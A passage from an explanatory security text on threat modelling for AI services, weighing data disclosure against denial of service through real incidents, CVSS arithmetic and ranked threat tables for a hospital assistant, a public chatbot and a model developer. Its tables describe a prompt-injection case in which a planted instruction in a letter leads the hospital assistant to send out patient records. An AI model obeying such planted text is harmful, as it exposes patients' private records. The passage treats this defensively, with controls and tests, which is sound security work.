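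These biases distort the public figures in different directions, so the analyst can't correct the figures by a fixed factor. She can use the figures to check that she hasn't forgotten a type of attack, and estimate frequency from the hospital's own records. The hospital's login system records suspicious sign-ins, its inference server records long waits, and its help desk staff know how often the assistant was down. The gateway can also count blocked attempts.

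### OpenAI in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025

Individual incidents show more about the consequences. OpenAI suffered both a leak and an attack on its service in 2023.

On 20 March, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. In an account published four days later, the company traced the leak to a bug in an open-source library that its servers used to fetch stored data. If a user's request was cancelled at the wrong moment, the data meant for that user stayed on the connection and could go to someone else. A change OpenAI had made to its servers caused a surge in cancelled requests. The bug may also have exposed payment details of about 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. The details included names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers.

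This ChatGPT leak happened without an attack. Its cause resembles the faults that GRIEF, the testing tool described earlier, looks for by cancelling requests at awkward moments.

On 8 November, ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for developers failed repeatedly. On its status page, OpenAI attributed the failures to abnormal traffic that looked like a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines send traffic at once to overwhelm a service. OpenAI reported no stolen data.

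The March leak eventually kept some users offline longer than the November attack. Italy's data-protection authority cited the leak, along with other complaints, when it ordered OpenAI at the end of March to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI then blocked access from Italy until 28 April. An analyst who records a leak only as a confidentiality problem may therefore underestimate the downtime it can cause, first while engineers stop the leak and later if a regulator intervenes.

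DeepSeek had problems with both information disclosure and availability within the same week. On 27 January 2025, as its chatbot was becoming popular worldwide, the company said that large-scale malicious attacks had forced it to limit new registrations. Existing users could still log in. DeepSeek gave few details, so outsiders couldn't easily tell how much of the strain came from attackers and how much from new users.

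Two days later, the security company Wiz reported finding a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats in plain text. Anyone who found the database could have run commands on it. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz made contact, but a stranger could already have copied the logs.

| Incident | How it came to light | What the company could restore | What it could not undo |
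|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2023 | Users saw other people's chat titles | The service and most of the chat history | Exposure of titles and payment details |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | The service failed | The service | Work that users lost while waiting |
| DeepSeek, registration limits | The company announced them | New registrations | Possibly some lost customers |
| DeepSeek, open database | Outside researchers found it | Control of the database | Any copies that others had made |

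The four incidents show why a team may focus too much on outages. Both outages were obvious at once, whereas DeepSeek learned from outsiders that its database was exposed. Four famous incidents can't establish how often outages or data exposures happen.

The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 and the signs of outside access that Rapid7 found on open Ollama servers suggest that quiet disclosure is more common than deliberate outages. But both organisations were looking for this kind of misuse, and their reports can't show how many operators suffered a deliberate outage without reporting it.

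### What a severity score leaves out

When suppliers announce a flaw, they usually include its score from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, an association of security-incident response teams, maintains the system. Many teams fix flaws in order of this score, so the formula behind it can determine which goal they treat as more important.

Suppose flaw A lets a remote attacker without a login stop a service completely but read only a little data. CERT.hr gave the flaw in NVIDIA's monitoring exporter the same two ratings, high for availability and low for confidentiality. Flaw B lets the same attacker read everything but barely slow the service. Neither flaw alters data or needs a user's help, and each affects only the component that contains it.

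Version 3.1 of CVSS assigns 0.56 to a high impact, 0.22 to a low one and 0 to none. With *C*, *I* and *A* for confidentiality, integrity and availability,

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)].

For flaw A, this gives

6.42 × [1 − 0.78 × 1 × 0.44] = 4.22.

A second number measures how easy the flaw is to exploit. The values for network access, low complexity, no login and no user involvement give

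8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89.

The two add up to slightly more than 8.1, which CVSS rounds up to 8.2. Flaw B has the same factors in a different order, so it also scores 8.2, and the hospital can't use the score to decide which flaw to fix first.

An owner can adjust the score by stating how much each property matters to the system. CVSS multiplies the impact by 1.5 for a high requirement and by 0.5 for a low one. If the owner needs secrecy much more than availability, the values for flaw A become 0.22 × 1.5 = 0.33 and 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.28, and its score is

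6.42 × [1 − 0.67 × 0.72] + 3.89 = 7.21, rounded up to 7.3.

With the requirements reversed, the values are 0.11 and 0.84, and the score is

6.42 × [1 − 0.89 × 0.16] + 3.89 = 9.39, rounded up to 9.4.

| Owner's requirements | Flaw A (stops the service) | Flaw B (exposes the data) |
|---|---|---|
| Both medium, or not stated | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Confidentiality high, availability low | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| Confidentiality low, availability high | 9.4 | 7.3 |
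| Both high | 9.7 | 9.7 |

The last row describes a common mistake. A hospital manager who is asked whether secrecy and availability matter will probably say that both are vital. Both flaws then score 9.7, so the adjustment has raised the scores without ranking the flaws. The analyst gets a more useful answer by asking about one component at a time, and asking which of two specific losses the manager would rather explain to the board.

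Even a well-adjusted score omits several things the hospital needs to know:

- **Recovery.** A high availability impact can mean a server that restarts in a minute or hardware that someone has to replace. A high confidentiality impact doesn't distinguish a password from a psychiatric history.
- **Money.** If an attacker runs up the bill while every answer arrives on time, nobody has read, altered or blocked anything. On a strict reading, all three impacts are zero, and so is the score.
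- **Attacks without a flaw.** A customer who copies a model within her quota exploits no bug, so there is nothing to score.
- **Likelihood.** FIRST's guide to version 3.1 states that CVSS measures severity and not risk. A score of 9.4 doesn't mean that an attack is likely.

### Putting a price on each loss

Von der Assen and colleagues' tool adds likelihood and money to the comparison. It links each threat to business losses such as penalties and damage to reputation. An expert estimates the lowest and highest loss from one incident, the lowest and highest number of incidents, and how confident she is in each range. The tool then simulates 100,000 outcomes. It draws the number of incidents from a Poisson distribution, which suits independent events, and the losses from a log-normal distribution, which allows for an occasional loss far above the expert's upper estimate.

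The tool reports three main figures: an optimistic loss that 20% of the simulated outcomes stay below, a middle value, and a pessimistic loss that 80% stay below. These can hide the very event that worries the hospital most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital expects one serious leak in 20 years at a cost of $6 million, and four outages a year at $75,000 each. The average yearly losses are equal:

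leak: 0.05 × $6,000,000 = $300,000

outages: 4 × $75,000 = $300,000

In about 95% of years there is no leak, so the optimistic, middle and pessimistic losses from leaks are all zero. The pessimistic loss from outages is about $450,000, from six outages in a year. Someone who compared only these figures would spend the whole security budget on protection against outages. The tool also draws a curve showing how likely the loss is to exceed any given amount, and the $6 million leak would appear at its far end.

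The average losses are equal, so the hospital has to decide how much it fears a rare but very expensive year. A large hospital group with good insurance might treat the two losses as equal, but a small hospital that could close after a $6 million loss has good reason to put the leak first. Neither calculation counts injuries, such as a patient who bleeds because her doctor couldn't check a drug. The analyst should list these separately, because a manager who sees only a dollar figure can't tell whether it includes them.

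The order of the steps can also bias the result. The tool by von der Assen and colleagues highlights threats to the user's chosen asset and security property for review first. When they tested it on a clinical-data platform, the business representatives cared most about confidentiality and privacy. An analyst who starts with "patient data" and "confidentiality" will find many leaks. She should then go through the diagram again with "the drug check" and "availability", preferably with a nurse or pharmacist who knows what happens on the ward during an outage.

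### The hospital's threat model

The hospital can complete the threat model for its assistant, which runs on four rented GPUs and searches the patient-record database. The first table assumes that the hospital has a login check but hasn't yet adopted the controls listed in the second table. Each threat's rank reflects its likelihood, the harm it would cause, whether the hospital could undo that harm, and whether staff would have another way to do their work.

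| Rank | Threat | Attacker | Component | Goal | Evidence of likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A planted instruction makes the assistant send out many records | Anyone who can send the hospital a letter | Prompt assembly | Disclosure | Researchers analysed a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot; public databases hold few cases |
| 2 | Useless searches overload the record database | A thief with a login, or the writer of a letter | Record database | Denial | MITRE rates attacks that cause wasted work as Feasible |
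| 3 | A stolen login exposes records | A thief with a nurse's password | Gateway and record search | Disclosure | Needs little skill; the hospital's login records show how often it happens |
| 4 | The provider's machines stop | A hostile administrator, or nobody | Inference service | Denial | Accidental outages are common; deliberate ones seem rare |
| 5 | An intruder reads prompts and weights from memory | Someone with an administrator's account | Host memory and HBM | Disclosure | Eclypsium demonstrated access to memory, but under demanding conditions |
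| 6 | Long prompts fill the KV cache | A thief with a nurse's password | Inference server | Denial | Measured in laboratories; MITRE rates denial of AI service as Demonstrated |
| 7 | The model repeats clinical notes from its training | A user with an account | Trained model | Disclosure | Shown for famous books; uncertain for clinical notes |
| 8 | Another tenant reads leftover data | A tenant on the same hardware | GPU and host memory | Disclosure | Shown on other makers' GPUs; NVIDIA confirmed that the flaw did not affect its own |

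The planted instruction ranks first because the attacker needs no account, the assistant can search every patient's record, and the hospital can't retrieve records once they leak. The overloaded database has been studied less than a complete failure of the provider, but it ranks higher because doctors would lose access to the records as well as the assistant.

The fourth and fifth threats, an outage and an intruder who reads memory, were the hardest to order. The intruder can do much more lasting harm but has to get past the provider's defences first, while the hospital can expect some outages every year. A hospital with reason to distrust its provider should rank the intruder above the outage.

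The list omits cost exhaustion because the hospital pays a fixed rent for its GPUs. If the hospital later decides to let the provider add machines automatically, the analyst should add cost exhaustion to the list before the engineers change the setting.

| Rank | Harm | Main control | Remaining risk | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permanent exposure of many patients | Retrieve only the record of the letter's patient; block outside links and images | That one patient's record | Put a harmless instruction in a test letter and check that nothing leaves the network |
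| 2 | Staff lose the assistant and the records | Limit searches per question; let the assistant search a separate copy | The main database can fail for other reasons | Run the permitted maximum on the copy and time a record search on a ward |
| 3 | Exposure of every record that the nurse may open | Second proof of identity; access only to current patients | The nurse's current patients | From a test account, ask about a patient on another ward |
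| 4 | No drug checks through the assistant | A second provider with the model loaded; a pharmacist on call | A shared login service can stop both copies | Disconnect the first provider in a drill and time the first answer |
| 5 | Exposure of current prompts and the trained weights | Confidential computing with updated firmware | An attacker who can open the server | Offer the key service an outdated attestation report and check that it refuses |
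| 6 | Long waits until engineers block the account | A limit on the memory each user can occupy | Several stolen accounts at a busy hour | Send the largest permitted requests from one test account and time a second user's answer |
| 7 | Exposure of past patients | Remove names and repeated text before training; filter the answers | Paraphrased notes | Add invented notes to the training data and try to extract them |
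| 8 | Exposure of fragments of prompts or weights | A written commitment to clear memory | The provider may not keep it | Ask the provider to demonstrate clearing on a spare machine |

Each test needs a pass mark before anyone runs it. For the sixth threat, the hospital might require that the second user's answer starts within two seconds. Without a figure agreed in advance, the team may be tempted to accept whatever result it gets. The engineers should run the load tests on a copy of the system, because overloading the live one would cause an outage.

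The last test is weaker than the others because a demonstration shows only that the provider can clear memory, not that it does so every time a customer leaves. The hospital can't check this from its own account, so the entry stays open even if the demonstration succeeds.

The ranking shows which threats matter most, but the hospital doesn't have to address them in that order. Blocking outside links and limiting searches are small changes to its own application, which the engineers could make this week. A second provider takes months of negotiation. The hospital shouldn't wait until then to address the sixth threat, because a memory limit for each user is also easy to add.

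The controls change the ranking too. With the first control in place, a planted instruction exposes one patient instead of thousands. Provider outages may then deserve more attention, since they are still possible even with a second provider, though less of a problem. The analyst should rank the remaining risks again after each major change.

For this hospital, disclosure matters somewhat more at first, mainly because staff can still work without the assistant. That could change even if the software stays the same. If the pharmacy decided to release certain drugs only after the assistant had checked them, delays that are now a nuisance would hold up treatment, and the second and fourth threats would move to the top. To test whether the wards can cope without the assistant, the hospital can switch it off for an hour, with warning and extra staff.

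### A public chatbot with open weights

A company might offer a free public chatbot that runs on a model whose weights anyone can download. It can remove theft of the weights and copying of the model through queries from its list of threats. It also has many more possible attackers, because anyone can send a request and the company doesn't know who most of its users are.

Publishing a model's weights removes one confidentiality threat but makes some denial-of-service attacks easier. An attacker can download the model and search for inputs that use a lot of compute on her own machine, where the company can't see her. In *Chatter Attack*, the smallest model's answers grew much longer when the attacker had the weights than when she didn't.

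The company also pays for every useless token, with no user payments to cover the cost. Requests that could exhaust its budget or its GPUs therefore belong at the top of the list of threats. The main controls are a memory limit per user, a cap on the length of answers and a maximum daily bill.

Users' conversations still need to be kept secret even though the weights are public. DeepSeek had published its models' weights, but the open database still exposed chats and keys. A leak of stored chats is therefore second on the list, and it should move to first if the company keeps years of conversations under users' real names. The company can cheaply move it down by deleting chats after a day, since deleted chats can't leak a year later, but this also removes a history that some users want.

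A chatbot outage does less harm to each person than an outage at the hospital, because most users can switch to another chatbot. The company may suffer more than its users, since some won't come back. A company that runs its chatbot for a crisis helpline can't assume its users could switch, so it should treat availability much as the hospital treats its record database.

### A developer with unreleased weights

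Information disclosure matters more than denial of service for a developer that has trained a valuable model but hasn't released it. An outage doesn't affect any outside users, and if the servers stop for a day, researchers lose a day's work and restart from the last saved copy of the model. The developer can't undo the loss if someone steals the weights.

Model extraction through queries also drops off this list, but unlike with the chatbot, the reason is that no outsider can send queries yet. It should return on the day of release. The main attackers are employees, intruders with an employee's account, malicious software libraries and administrators at a cloud provider. The analyst should look first at storage, where complete copies of the weights may remain for months, and then at the memory of the machines that run them.

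The size of the weights gives the developer a control that is of little use to the hospital. Suppose they fill 2 terabytes. Over a connection of 1 gigabit a second, a thief could send them out in

2 × 10¹² × 8 / 10⁹ = 16,000 seconds,

or about four and a half hours. If the developer limits all outgoing traffic from those machines to 10 megabits a second, the same theft takes more than 18 days, which leaves much more time to notice it. A 40-kilobyte patient history would leave through the slower connection in about 0.03 seconds. The limit also doesn't protect the developer's written training methods, which may fit in a file not much larger than the patient history and could help a competitor build a similar model.

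This developer can reasonably make its security checks fail closed, so that if the attestation service is down, the machines wait. Researchers will complain, and an attacker could slow the project by attacking the checks, but a pause does far less harm than the theft of a model.

An intruder deleting every saved copy of the weights is one denial-of-service threat that should still rank high, because a restart can't bring back the months of training lost. The developer needs at least one backup that ordinary administrators can't delete, but every backup is another copy an intruder could steal. Encrypting the backup and splitting the key between two people reduces that risk, provided both people are available when the developer needs the backup.

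| Rank | Hospital assistant | Public chatbot with open weights | Developer with unreleased weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted instruction sends out records (disclosure) | Costly requests exhaust the GPUs or the budget (denial) | Insider or intruder copies weights from storage (disclosure) |
| 2 | Searches overload the record database (denial) | Stored chats leak (disclosure) | Administrator reads weights from memory (disclosure) |
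| 3 | Stolen login exposes records (disclosure) | A crafted input crashes the server (denial) | Intruder deletes every copy of the weights (denial) |
| 4 | Provider's machines stop (denial) | Provider's machines stop (denial) | Malicious library sends out training methods (disclosure) |
| 5 | Intruder reads memory (disclosure) | Eavesdropper identifies the topic of a chat (disclosure) | Outage pauses the research (denial) |

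All three could run the same inference server on the same type of GPU, and a flaw in that server would have the same published score for each of them. If it were flaw A, which stops the service, the chatbot company should install the fix that night. The developer could wait for its next maintenance window, unless the flaw also exposed the weights. The hospital should first check whether the flaw could affect the record database and, if so, install the fix that night.
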